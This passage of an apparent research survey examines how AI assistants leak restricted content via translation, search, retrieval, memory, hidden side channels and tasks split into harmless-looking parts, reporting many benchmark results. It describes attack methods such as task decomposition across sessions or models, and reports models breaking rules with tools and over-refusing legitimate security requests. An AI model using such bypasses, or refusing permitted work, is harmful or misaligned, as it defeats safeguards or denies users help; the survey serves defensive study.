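Refusal rates varied far more between models than between tasks. Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the offensiveness ratings, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10%. In the Qwen family, the rate for 32-billion-parameter models fell from 17.27% to zero between versions 1.5 and 2.5. But the rate rose from 0.19% for Gemma 7B to 13.18% for its successor, Gemma 2 9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have misclassified some answers that apologised before giving a rating.

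### When processing a text counts as a leak

Maskey and colleagues consider it correct for a model to process a harmful text that it would have refused to write, in tasks such as translation. The title of the paper by Fu and colleagues describes summarisation as a form of attack, which treats the same behaviour as a gap in safety training. A developer who accepts one view will train the model out of behaviour that is correct under the other.

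Looking at what the text contains resolves some of the disagreement. Maskey and colleagues describe refusing to translate a question about making a poisonous gas as a mistake. The question contains no instructions, so neither does its translation. Much of the sensitive text in the 2026 study came from collections of questions and requests that researchers wrote to test refusals. Processing such text is usually harmless, but this doesn't settle what an assistant should do with text that contains the restricted content itself.

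Whether the assistant may summarise such instructions depends mainly on who supplied the text. OpenAI's transformation exception permits the assistant to summarise instructions that the user pasted in, so a refusal would be an error. If the user gives only the title and the assistant finds or recalls the instructions itself, the summary is a leak, even if it is word for word the same.

In the 2026 study, the texts were part of the user's message, so under a policy like OpenAI's, most of the refusals to translate or classify them were errors, as Maskey and colleagues say. Such processing would be a leak if the assistant had produced or retrieved the restricted content itself.

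Some tasks add to the text the user supplies, so who supplied it does not settle every case. Continuing a harmful passage requires the assistant to write new material, so the request is not justified by the user already having the beginning. Rephrasing is in between, since correcting the grammar of a speech adds little, but making it more persuasive adds something the user may not have been able to write. Maskey and colleagues use a persuasive rewrite of a call to bomb civilian infrastructure as an example of a request the model should refuse. They accept refusals on open-ended tasks because the output can restate harmful content. That reason would also apply to translation, which restates the entire text, but they classify translation as benign. Whether the assistant adds material therefore separates the tasks more cleanly than whether it repeats what it was given.

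Some harm also comes from other people seeing the text, and then it hardly matters that the user already has it. Someone who asks for a hateful slogan on a sign or in another language already knows the slogan. An argument based on what the user learns therefore works well for dangerous instructions but poorly for propaganda or harassment, where a translation may reach readers whom the original could not. Permitting all transformations of supplied text accepts this risk, but forbidding them makes the assistant useless to moderators, journalists and the people whom the messages target.

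None of these task experiments compared how a model handled the same restricted text when the user supplied it and when the model retrieved it from a source. Their refusal rates therefore show how often a model refuses when users supply the text, but not whether it applies a different standard to text it retrieves itself.

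## Experiments with search, tools and memory

When a user pastes in a text, the assistant only has to decide what to write. An assistant that retrieves the text itself first decides whether to search or call another tool. The results then enter its context (everything the model can read while it writes), and it writes an answer. Memory works similarly, except that the product often loads stored notes without the model deciding to.

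A policy can apply before a search, to its results, and to the assistant's answer. If a student asks the school's assistant to find the answers to next week's test, it can decline to search. If an innocent search for revision material turns up the answer key, the search tool can remove it from the results. If the tool misses it, the assistant can leave it out of its answer. Declining to search takes the least work, but the assistant has to decide without seeing the results.

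### The decision to search

Most studies score only the final answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured the decision whether to fetch a web page separately from the answer. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a page that directly helped with it. They instructed the models to consider whether a request was appropriate and safe before fetching anything. A model that fetched the page received a saved copy and then wrote its answer. The requests were in English and six other languages, while the link and the page stayed the same.

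The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the translated ones, and the average rate rose for each of the ten models. To check whether models call tools more readily in other languages whatever the request, the study also included harmless requests to summarise a page. In the four closed models, which their developers offer only as a service, harmless requests led to a fetch about 95% of the time both in English and in one language with little digital text. The rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% to 73.3%, so these models had become much less selective about which requests they acted on.

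The same happened when the closed models were given no link and had to decide whether to look something up. They tried to for 14.9% of the harmful requests in English and 23.9% to 57.9% of those in the other languages.

An assistant may look up a dangerous subject to give safety advice, so a search is not itself a leak. But searches and harmful answers tend to occur together. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied search agents, which write their own queries and read the results before they answer. On two sets of plainly harmful requests, the agents gave the fewest harmful answers when they did not search and the most when a judge model rated at least one of their queries unsafe. Searching may not have caused the harmful answers, since a model inclined to help with a request will probably both search for it and answer it.

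A model can also refuse in words and still try to use a tool in a forbidden way. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports this behaviour in six leading models, including 219 cases where the instructions reinforced the safety rules. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026), two models handled simulated financial transactions under fixed rules. Both always followed the rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools.

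These experiments concern forbidden actions, so they are relevant to leaks mainly when an action reveals content, as when the school's marking program prints the answer key. Then a check on the tool may help more than a warning to the model. The runtime checks in *Mind the GAP* reduced information leakage in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

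### What retrieved material does to the answer

Some products add documents to every request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, eight of the models gave considerably more unsafe answers. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

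Harmful information from Wikipedia can explain only some of the unsafe answers. Just 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained any, and 7.9% of Llama's answers were unsafe even when all five paragraphs were safe. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned an article on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases, it added material from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust, with unsafe answers rising only from 0.3% to 0.7% when the paragraphs were safe.

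Gemma 7B seemed to be an exception because it gave slightly fewer unsafe answers with safe paragraphs than with none. Some of this apparent safety came from being bad at using documents, since it declined 22.2% of harmless questions in a separate test and answered only 42.5% correctly.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the effects of different documents by choosing them in advance. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions with known answers and compared each reply with the expected one. The table shows the percentage of correct replies, which is closer to a delivery rate than a refusal count is.

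| Model | No documents | Documents include the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model answered correctly far more often when the documents contained the answers. With unrelated documents, the models often declined only because they could not find the information. Such a refusal offers no protection once the model has the right document, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted it separately from a refusal on safety grounds.

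According to three safety classifiers, documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer made Qwen clearly more harmful and Phi slightly more so, while the other three models stayed near or below their original rates. This is weaker evidence that safe documents can be dangerous than An and colleagues found.

#### Does any retrieved text weaken refusal?

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 84% of the time on average without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with either of two web search agents. Instructions to consider ethics and safety before searching and to check the answer afterwards raised the averages to between 70% and 75%. The answers also got worse with retrieval, so the change was more than a drop in refusal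 phrases.

Retrieving more documents, or more accurate ones, made little further difference. Yu and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens a model's safeguards. But their agents searched for the subject of each request, so nearly all the documents were probably relevant. In the table above, unrelated documents had the opposite effect.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) directly varied the relevance of the web pages that models retrieved. A judge model scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full help). Eight open models averaged 1.80 without a page, 2.66 after fetching a relevant page and 1.72 after fetching an irrelevant one. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with a relevant one. The subject of the retrieved text therefore seems to matter much more than its presence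 or length.

Even relevant pages that argued against the harmful behaviour raised the average score to 2.25. The harmful details in the model's answers were often missing from the page, which suggests that the subject prompted the model to draw on its own knowledge. Among six closed models, the same kind of page raised scores by less than 0.1 points in three, by 0.22 in one, and by 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models. All six are now old, and these studies don't show how large the effect is in the leading models of late 2026.

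#### Pasted and fetched pages

The same experiment compares supplied text with retrieved text. Answers averaged 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched it. The difference is small, and three of the eight models averaged slightly higher with supplied text. OpenAI's policy gives the assistant more freedom with text the user supplies than with text it fetches from a title or link, but these models did not show the extra caution with fetched text that this policy would require. The comparison is not an exact test of the policy, because the users asked for harmful help based on the page, not for a translation or summary of it.

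The timing of the fetch also mattered. The average fell to 2.44 if the model had fetched the page in an earlier turn, before the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues think a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun acting on it, which would explain part of the extra risk when the fetch comes after the request.

### When a harmless answer is not a refusal

The language experiment shows that a low harm rate can be misleading. Nawal and colleagues examined what the models wrote after fetching the page. In the four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 64.3% of the answers to English requests were harmful, compared with 52.7% across four languages with little digital text. From these figures alone, the models would seem safer in those four languages.

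The models often hadn't understood the request. In a separate test without tools, they correctly stated the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the requests in the four languages. An estimated 22.0% of their answers in those languages did nothing useful with the task, up from 8.2% in English, while refusals stayed near 25%. Excluding copyright requests, the harm rate fell by about ten percentage points on requests the models didn't understand, but did not fall on those they did.

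The harm rate also counts only requests that led to a fetch, and these models fetched the page 92.1% of the time in the four languages, compared with 61.7% in English. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives a harmful answer rate of roughly 39% across all English requests and 48% across all translated ones. The rate was higher for translated requests because the models fetched the page more often, even though each fetch was less likely to end in a harmful answer.

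The closed models understood more, and their harm rate after a fetch rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the four languages. It reached 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, which models handle better. The small models' poor language skills had accidentally protected their users.

Telling the model to answer in the page's language increased harm, at least in the closed models, while translating only the page did not do so consistently. Among requests that led to a fetch under both instructions, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% when the model had to answer in English to 57.4% when it had to answer in the page's language. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

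Nawal and colleagues then had a judge model sort the answers that had counted as harmless. In the small models, only 40.0% of those in Chinese and Hindi were real refusals, while 51.5% cited the language as an excuse or failed to give a usable answer. In two of the languages with less text, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% were language excuses or failures. Some of the failures were vague, generic answers that may have been deliberately unhelpful. Without those, the 51.5% and 79.2% figures fall to 34.5% and 62.5%. In the closed models, between 77% and 91% of the harmless answers were refusals, depending on the language.

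No human checked the judge's categories, and no native speaker checked the harm labels in the four languages with little text. The exact percentages are uncertain, although the comprehension test supports the same conclusion. The fetch rates don't depend on a judge, because a computer can record whether the model called the tool.

### Research agents

A research agent plans a task, runs many searches and compiles the results into a report. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, gave harmful requests to seven models, first alone and then as part of such an agent. QwQ-32B responded without a standard refusal phrase 7% of the time on its own and 49% of the time inside the agent.

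The size of the increase depends a lot on the measure. For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, 77% of the agent's responses contained no refusal phrase, but a judge model classified only 10% as non-refusals. For QwQ, the two figures were closer, at 49% and 42%. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each report fulfilled the request and gave valuable detail. That score rose for every model, from almost zero to around 2 on their scale, so the agents refused less and also provided more substance.

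To find out why, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect signals of harm and refusal in QwQ's internal state. Both signals were weak while the agent was searching. When it wrote the report, its internal state indicated that the material was harmful, but the refusal signal stayed weak. This resembles what Xu and colleagues found with restated messages. However, Chen and colleagues did not change the internal state to see whether refusals returned.

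The experiment did not measure uplift, because nobody compared the reports with what a person could compile from the same websites. Still, a research agent contributes by selecting and ordering the facts for its user, even when every source is public.

Search makes some models more harmful, but not all. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% of one set of requests when it answered alone and 27.3% as a search agent. Further training to answer factual questions accurately raised the figure to 36.3%. Search made no clear difference to the 14-billion-parameter version, which gave harmful answers to 8.8% of requests alone and 7.9% as an agent.

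### Controls at the three steps

Zhan and colleagues also tested ways to make the 7-billion-parameter agent safer. For the version trained only for accuracy, blocking unsafe queries lowered the harm rate from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%. These filters probably did little because the model could still produce harmful answers from its own knowledge and from safe documents. They trained another version for both accuracy and safety, rewarding safe queries as well as safe, helpful answers. Its harm rate was 0.2%, and it was just as accurate on ordinary questions.

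Filters on web pages had the same weakness in Nawal and colleagues' study of relevance. A safety classifier that read only the page flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled harm. When it also read the harmful request, it flagged 86.1% of the request-page pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. With a neutral request to summarise the same harmful pages, it flagged only 35.0%. The classifier was reacting mostly to the request, so it offers little protection when someone makes an innocent-looking request for a summary of restricted text.

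Checking the finished answer worked better. With an output classifier in place, only 5.1% of answers written after a fetch were still harmful, compared with 3.6% of those written without a fetch. But the classifier also flagged between 21% and 25% of harmless answers, a level of over-blocking that few schools would accept.

### When stored information surfaces in another task

With memory, a model may not need to search, because the product may already have put the information in its context. Research on memory usually tests whether a fact the user shared for one purpose appears where it does not belong. CIMemories (2025), a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests this with invented user profiles. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the benchmark to study the effects of further training, each task comes with labels for which facts are necessary and which are inappropriate.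 For example, a bank loan application needs the user's income but not his medical history. The score is the rate at which inappropriate facts appear in the model's answer.

This measures restraint at the last step, since the model receives everything and has to choose what to use. But *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the released data lacks labels and that many memories make sense only alongside others. It therefore relied on PersistBench (Pulipaka and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether memories leak between areas of a user's life and whether they make the assistant more likely to flatter the user.

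Both benchmarks supply finished memories that already contain each sensitive fact. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested facts that emerge only when separate pieces of information are combined, in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A third session contains a public directory in which the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. None of these is revealing alone. If the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant might mention the counselling, even though the list doesn't require it.

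They wrote 288 such cases and ran them through six memory systems, with the same small model writing every answer. They told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. It stated the whole sensitive link in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% of cases when it was given the full conversations.

Some memory systems may have leaked less because they delivered the relevant details to the model less often. The system with the lowest leak rate delivered all of the details in only 60.2% of trials, while the one with the highest delivered them every time. When the details did reach the model, it stated the link in 10.8% to 14.4% of its answers, depending on the system. The model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks under any system, so a more capable model could leak much more or much less.

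A filter that inspects each memory as the system stores it could not have prevented these leaks, because the sensitive link did not yet exist. This is the compilation problem again, except that the assistant compiles the information without anyone asking. Yang and colleagues found that removing the clues that connected one session to another could change what the model revealed, even when every sensitive detail was still visible. Limiting those connections may therefore protect users with fewer drawbacks than deleting the details.

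These tests involve one person's memories, so they don't show how often a teacher's stored key would reach a student.

Memories can also affect refusals even when they contain nothing sensitive. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. Some harmless records turned a safe response into an unsafe one, apparently because they described steps to carry out, which made the agent more likely to act.

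### Harmless answers that carry a secret

All these benchmarks look for restricted content in what the assistant writes. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can miss leaks. The researchers gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then collected the models' answers to ordinary, unrelated requests and trained a separate model to guess the secret from them.

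When the secret had two digits, the guesses were always right for two of the eight models. With four digits, the best result was 82% correct, compared with 0.01% by chance. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% by chance. Two models leaked nothing measurable once the secret had four or more digits.

The models probably leaked their secrets because they avoided the values they were protecting. A person who must not say "seven" may never choose it when a friend asks for a random number, and a friend who notices this can work out the secret. Models that avoided their secrets more strongly leaked more, as did models with more elaborate confidentiality instructions. For one model, the attacker guessed no better than chance when the instruction was terse, but recovered 64.3% of the digits when the model had a long policy.

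An output classifier would not flag any of these answers, because none of them states or implies the secret, but the formal leakage measures would still count a leak. The method works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and has studied that particular model, and if the instructions single out a specific value to protect.

The results were also much weaker for ordinary personal facts. Fairoze and colleagues used the CIMemories profiles to test whether routine answers revealed facts such as a health condition. Their trained model detected 63.8% of the facts that were present but also reported about 32% of those that were absent. A judge that simply read the text detected 8.2% of the present facts, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false-alarm rate, the trained model detected 14.0%, so the answers did reveal some information about a person's memories, but far too little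 to infer them reliably.

### Deleting the knowledge

A developer could try to avoid these problems by removing restricted knowledge from the model. Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if certain material had never been in its training data. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues argued that even perfect unlearning is not enough to control content, because a model can use information in its context without any change to its parameters. Deleted knowledge can therefore return through a document, a search result or the user's own explanation. They concluded that providers would still have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

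Suppose a developer deleted all of a model's information about one particular cake. The model would still have information about ovens, butter and sponge, so if given the recipe, it could scale the quantities, suggest a substitute for the eggs and explain why the last attempt sank. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete so much about baking that the model could no longer help with any cake.

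Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results support the central step of this argument, although they did not study unlearning. On harmless questions, their five models answered fewer than 10% correctly without documents and between 82% and 92% when the documents included the answer. Missing stored knowledge therefore mattered little once the information was in the context. Their harmful questions are less useful here, because a model that answers wrongly without documents may either not know the answer or be unwilling to give it.

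Unlearning can still remove one source of leaks. In several of the retrieval experiments, the page was safe and the model added the harmful details from memory, which it could not do if it no longer had them. Unlearning also reduces the assistant's uplift if the user then has to find the material elsewhere, but it achieves very little if the assistant can find it with a search.

Deletion can also be incomplete. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, attackers recovered supposedly deleted text without first putting any of it back into the context.

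## Experiments that split one task into many requests

Content that reaches the user through a search or a translation usually passes through the assistant in one piece, so a check in the right place can find it. But when a user splits a task into small requests, the assistant may never see or write the whole, and the user combines the answers afterwards, where the result can't be checked.

Researchers call splitting a task this way decomposition. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it as a set of requests that achieve a harmful aim together, although none achieves it alone. This makes decomposition the hardest route to block with a rule that applies to single messages. A better classifier is more likely to recognise a translated answer key, because the translation is still an answer key. But it would only confirm that the assistant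 may answer a question about one method in algebra, so the rule could stop the divided task only by refusing questions it otherwise allows.

### One conversation, separate sessions or different models

What the assistant or its provider can know depends on where the requests go. Within one conversation, the assistant can usually read the earlier requests before it answers the latest. *SEAM* (2026) shows how much this can matter in everyday tasks such as booking a session for a group of guests. Judging whether a booking is safe requires combining a page about a person with a page about the thing to be booked. A model could not tell harmful bookings from harmless ones when it saw only one of these pages, but it usually could when it saw them all. However, according to the benchmark's full title, agents recognise such harm and "Commit It Anyway", so seeing every part does not guarantee a refusal.

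When the requests are split across separate sessions, the model receives each one without the others and can't assess them together. The provider may still have all of them stored under one account.

If the user gives the parts to different models, perhaps from different companies, there may be no provider that sees them all. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) first demonstrated this case in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observed that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless work with easy but harmful work. A capable model with strong safeguards will do the hard part, and a weaker model with poor safeguards will do the rest. At the school, the assistant might explain the method for question 7, as its rules allow, and the student might then work out the answer on a pocket calculator, without either tool breaking a rule.

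On 300 harmful programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. Dividing each task between them raised the success rate to 42.7%. Jones and colleagues also had each model do both parts of the divided task, which helped very little, so most of the gain came from combining the models. The gain also depended on the weaker model. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25.3% of the time alone, and adding Opus raised this only to 31.3%. GPT-4 judged the results, security experts didn't check them, and all these models are now old. Still, a developer that tests only its own model would miss this kind of misuse however good the model is, because the model never produces anything harmful.

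### DecompBench

DecompBench measures how agents handle divided tasks in workplace software such as databases, messaging systems and cloud storage. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built it because earlier benchmarks had taken existing harmful tasks and split them afterwards, which could leave parts that were harmful by themselves. They set four criteria for a valid task:

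- The whole task is harmful.
- It requires several steps that depend on each other.
- Each part is harmless alone, and completing all the parts completes the task.
- The whole task is too hard for a weak model without safeguards, since otherwise nobody would need to divide it.

The experiment used 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, harassment and financial crime, developed from 101 handwritten seed tasks. Dividing these tasks gave 1,522 parts, about six per task. Three guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or harmful) were given each part without the rest of its task, and labelled 96.5%, 97.0% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. On a sample of 150 parts, a human annotator agreed with each model's labels at least 94.7% of the time.

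Seven agents attempted every task both whole and divided into parts. The researchers cleared the conversation between parts, so the test represents separate sessions, although an agent could still see changes made in the software during earlier parts. They counted a divided task as refused if the agent refused any part, and as completed only if the result passed every check, which makes completion similar to a delivery rate. About three quarters of the checks used fixed rules, such as whether a database contained a particular row. The others relied at least partly on a judge model.

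| Agent | Whole: refused (%) | Whole: completed (%) | Divided: refused (%) | Divided: completed (%) | Divided: tried and failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 0 | 5.7 | 68.3 | 26.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 68.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 0 | 9.1 | 64.4 | 26.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 0 | 16.6 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 0 | 14.6 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
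| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 15.7 | 1.8 | 32.0 | 66.1 |

Six of the agents refused nearly all of the tasks when given them whole, and dividing the tasks lowered their refusal rates by 77 to 84 percentage points. The agents mostly completed the tasks they no longer refused, unlike in several of the experiments on wording and language.

The tasks also required skill. A small Llama model with its refusals removed attempted all 253 tasks whole and completed none. But Qwen3-Coder, which anyone can download, completed about one in six, so a user had less to gain from dividing those tasks among better-protected models.

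#### Why some divided tasks failed

Depending on the agent, refusals accounted for only 3% to 32% of the divided tasks it did not complete. In the rest, the agent tried and failed. For four of the seven agents, the most common cause of these failures was misusing the software, for example by sending a badly formed command. Agents also entered wrong or implausible content, failed to find the right table, ran out of steps, misunderstood the aim or lost a value that a later part needed. No single cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's failed attempts.

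GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than their developers' smaller models. Kothamasu and colleagues read some of the transcripts and attributed this to overthinking, but greater caution was also a factor. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and its higher refusal rate accounts for 11 of those points. Opus 5's completion rate was 25 points lower than Haiku 4.5's, and refusals account for 8 of those. DecompBench has no harmless divided tasks, so its results can't show whether the larger models would also refuse more of those.

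### Results that agree and disagree

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, found a similar willingness to answer in ordinary question answering. They split 600 harmful aims into five questions each and asked eight models each question in isolation. The models answered 89.7% of the questions without any refusal, partly refused 7.2% and fully refused 3.2%.

Partial refusals gave little protection. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2% of the questions, the most of any model, but its combined answers still did well when judge models compared their usefulness for the harmful aim. DeepSeek had the highest rate of full refusals, at 11.1%, and its combined answers did comparatively badly. An assistant can recognise a risk and decline part of a question but still supply a piece that the user needs.

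Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models' answers tended to be more useful once combined. Liao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. A better model imitates the answers implicit in its training data more closely, including any that would be dangerous together. They prove that the probability of a forbidden result differs from the probability with perfect imitation by at most

√(*k*Δ / 2)

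where *k* is the number of parts and Δ measures how far the model's answers are from perfect imitation, on average. With five parts and Δ = 0.02, the two probabilities are within about 22 percentage points of each other. But probabilities can never differ by more than 100 points, so with five parts the formula says nothing once Δ reaches 0.4. Since Δ adds up over every word of an answer, long answers could easily exceed that. The theorem explains how the risk could grow with model size, but the comparisons between models are better evidence that it does. Even these rely on judge models, some of which often disagreed with each other.

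Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that models resisted the separate parts much more than in DecompBench. On parts of 50 hard multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0% and GPT-5 48.3%. In DecompBench, GPT-5 refused at least one part in only 9.1% of tasks. The subject may explain the difference, since developers guard biology more closely than office software, or the biology parts may have looked less innocent.

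Dividing the questions still raised the share answered correctly from 3.0% to 46.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 1.3% to 50.6% with GPT-5. These increases exaggerate the uplift, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and the user could always guess. A fairer baseline is the score of the weak model that combined the answers, which did about as well as guessing when it worked alone.

Brown and colleagues also divided questions that a model was willing to answer directly, and found that this lowered accuracy. Dividing a question therefore helps a user only if the assistant would have refused the whole question. That may not hold for long office tasks, where smaller steps can be easier to carry out. Qwen3-Coder's completion rate doubled when the tasks were divided, but it also refused less often, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the steps being easier.

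### Does answering a harmless part show a fault?

Kothamasu and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards fail to account for intent that builds up over several requests. This fairly describes the whole system, but it does not show that the models misjudged the requests they received.

The guards' labels suggest that most parts looked harmless on their own. Each guard flagged between about 41 and 53 of the 1,522 parts. An agent that refused exactly the parts one guard flagged would have refused at most 21% of the tasks, even if every flagged part belonged to a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 16.6%. An agent could therefore have followed a sensible rule for single messages perfectly and still let through about four fifths of the divided tasks. When a benchmark selects parts for being harmless, low refusal rates reflect the limits of that rule more than the quality of the agents.

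This defence of the agents is incomplete, because they had more information than the guards. The guards read only the text of each part, while the agents worked in software that earlier parts had changed. A careful employee asked to send a file might look inside and wonder why it existed. DecompBench doesn't show how often the agents came across such evidence, so some of the low refusal rate could still be due to poor judgement.

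The defence is weaker within one conversation, where the assistant can read all the parts. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three agents on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark that spreads harmful tasks over several turns. GPT-5-mini's refusal rate fell from 46.0% on whole tasks to 24.4% on divided ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 54.5% to 19.5%. Both refused divided tasks three to four times as often as in DecompBench. The researchers suggest this is because MT-AgentRisk's parts are less innocent. Seeing earlier turns may also have helped the agents, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

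Agents seem able to make better use of the conversation. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) made agents consider safety evidence from earlier steps before choosing an action. It reports that fewer than 8% of attacks then succeeded, and that behaviour on harmless tasks was preserved. If one agent can do this and another with the same information does not, the second has a fault its developer can fix.

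An answer is therefore the assistant's mistake when information the assistant could see should have changed it. Answering the student's twentieth question is a mistake if the other nineteen are in the same conversation, but not if he asked them elsewhere.

### What refusing the parts would cost

A provider could respond by making its assistant refuse more of the parts. It would not need to refuse them all, since in DecompBench no task with a refused part ended in full success. The assistant would also refuse other people who ask for the same part, so the downside depends on how many of them there are.

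*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what share of harmless requests a defender would have to block to stop 91 harmful programming tasks. The tasks require 365 pieces of functionality in total, and the paper uses 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. It assumes an ideal defender that knows which piece each request is for but not who will combine the answers. To stop a task while blocking as few harmless requests as possible, this defender blocks the piece that the fewest ordinary users want, an approach similar to the keystone principle for classified information. In the simplest version of the model, stopping all 91 tasks would require blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would require blocking only 2.2%, because some tasks depend on a piece that few other people need.

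Those percentages apply only to users who want the same pieces. People with unrelated requests would be unaffected, so the overall loss to users could be much smaller. The figures also depend on how many harmless requests the researchers generated for each piece, and real demand may differ. But a real defender would do worse than an ideal one, because it would sometimes misidentify the pieces. These results fit the proof by Glukhov and colleagues that any guaranteed limit on leakage restricts some honest users.

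*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to weigh what legitimate users lose when a model refuses a request. It estimates how much an answer would help people protect their systems and how often legitimate users make such a request, then considers the benefit across all users. By that standard, steps that are common in ordinary work are poor candidates for refusal. For example, reading a database table is a step in some thefts, but it is also a large part of many people's jobs.

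Models already refuse too many legitimate requests in this field. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems and found that models refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing security terms such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such terms. Making models more suspicious of these terms would do little to catch a task split into requests that contain none of them.

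### Which tasks still need skill to reassemble

Most divided tasks are harder to reassemble than a numbered answer key. Sun and colleagues had a model divide each of 491 programming tasks and try to assemble the results. In 229 cases, a piece did not work or the pieces did not work together. The researchers allowed only one attempt, so a patient programmer might have fixed some of these failures. DecompBench shows a similar difficulty. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failed attempts, the first error came in the last third of the parts.

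The user does not have to supply the missing skill, because a model can do the assembling, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and Liao and colleagues. For work that takes place entirely on a computer, a user's inexperience may therefore offer little protection. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, but the models working alone often did better still, so novices who left more of the work to the models might have gained more.

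Physical work is different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices carried out tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from language models. Participants with access to the models did better at growing cells, but those who used them more did not get better results overall. Many laboratory tasks depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis.

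Neither trial divided its tasks to avoid refusals, so the trials show how far novices get with ordinary help, not how well they could reassemble a divided task. The experiments on division also do not show how often people divide tasks in practice. Kothamasu and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators divided their work, but Liao and colleagues note that estimating how common the practice is would require private usage records, which they lack.

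## Evidence from assistants in public use

Only AI companies hold the records that would show how often people get restricted content by indirect routes. Outsiders can test the finished products as customers, and the companies sometimes publish cases from their records.

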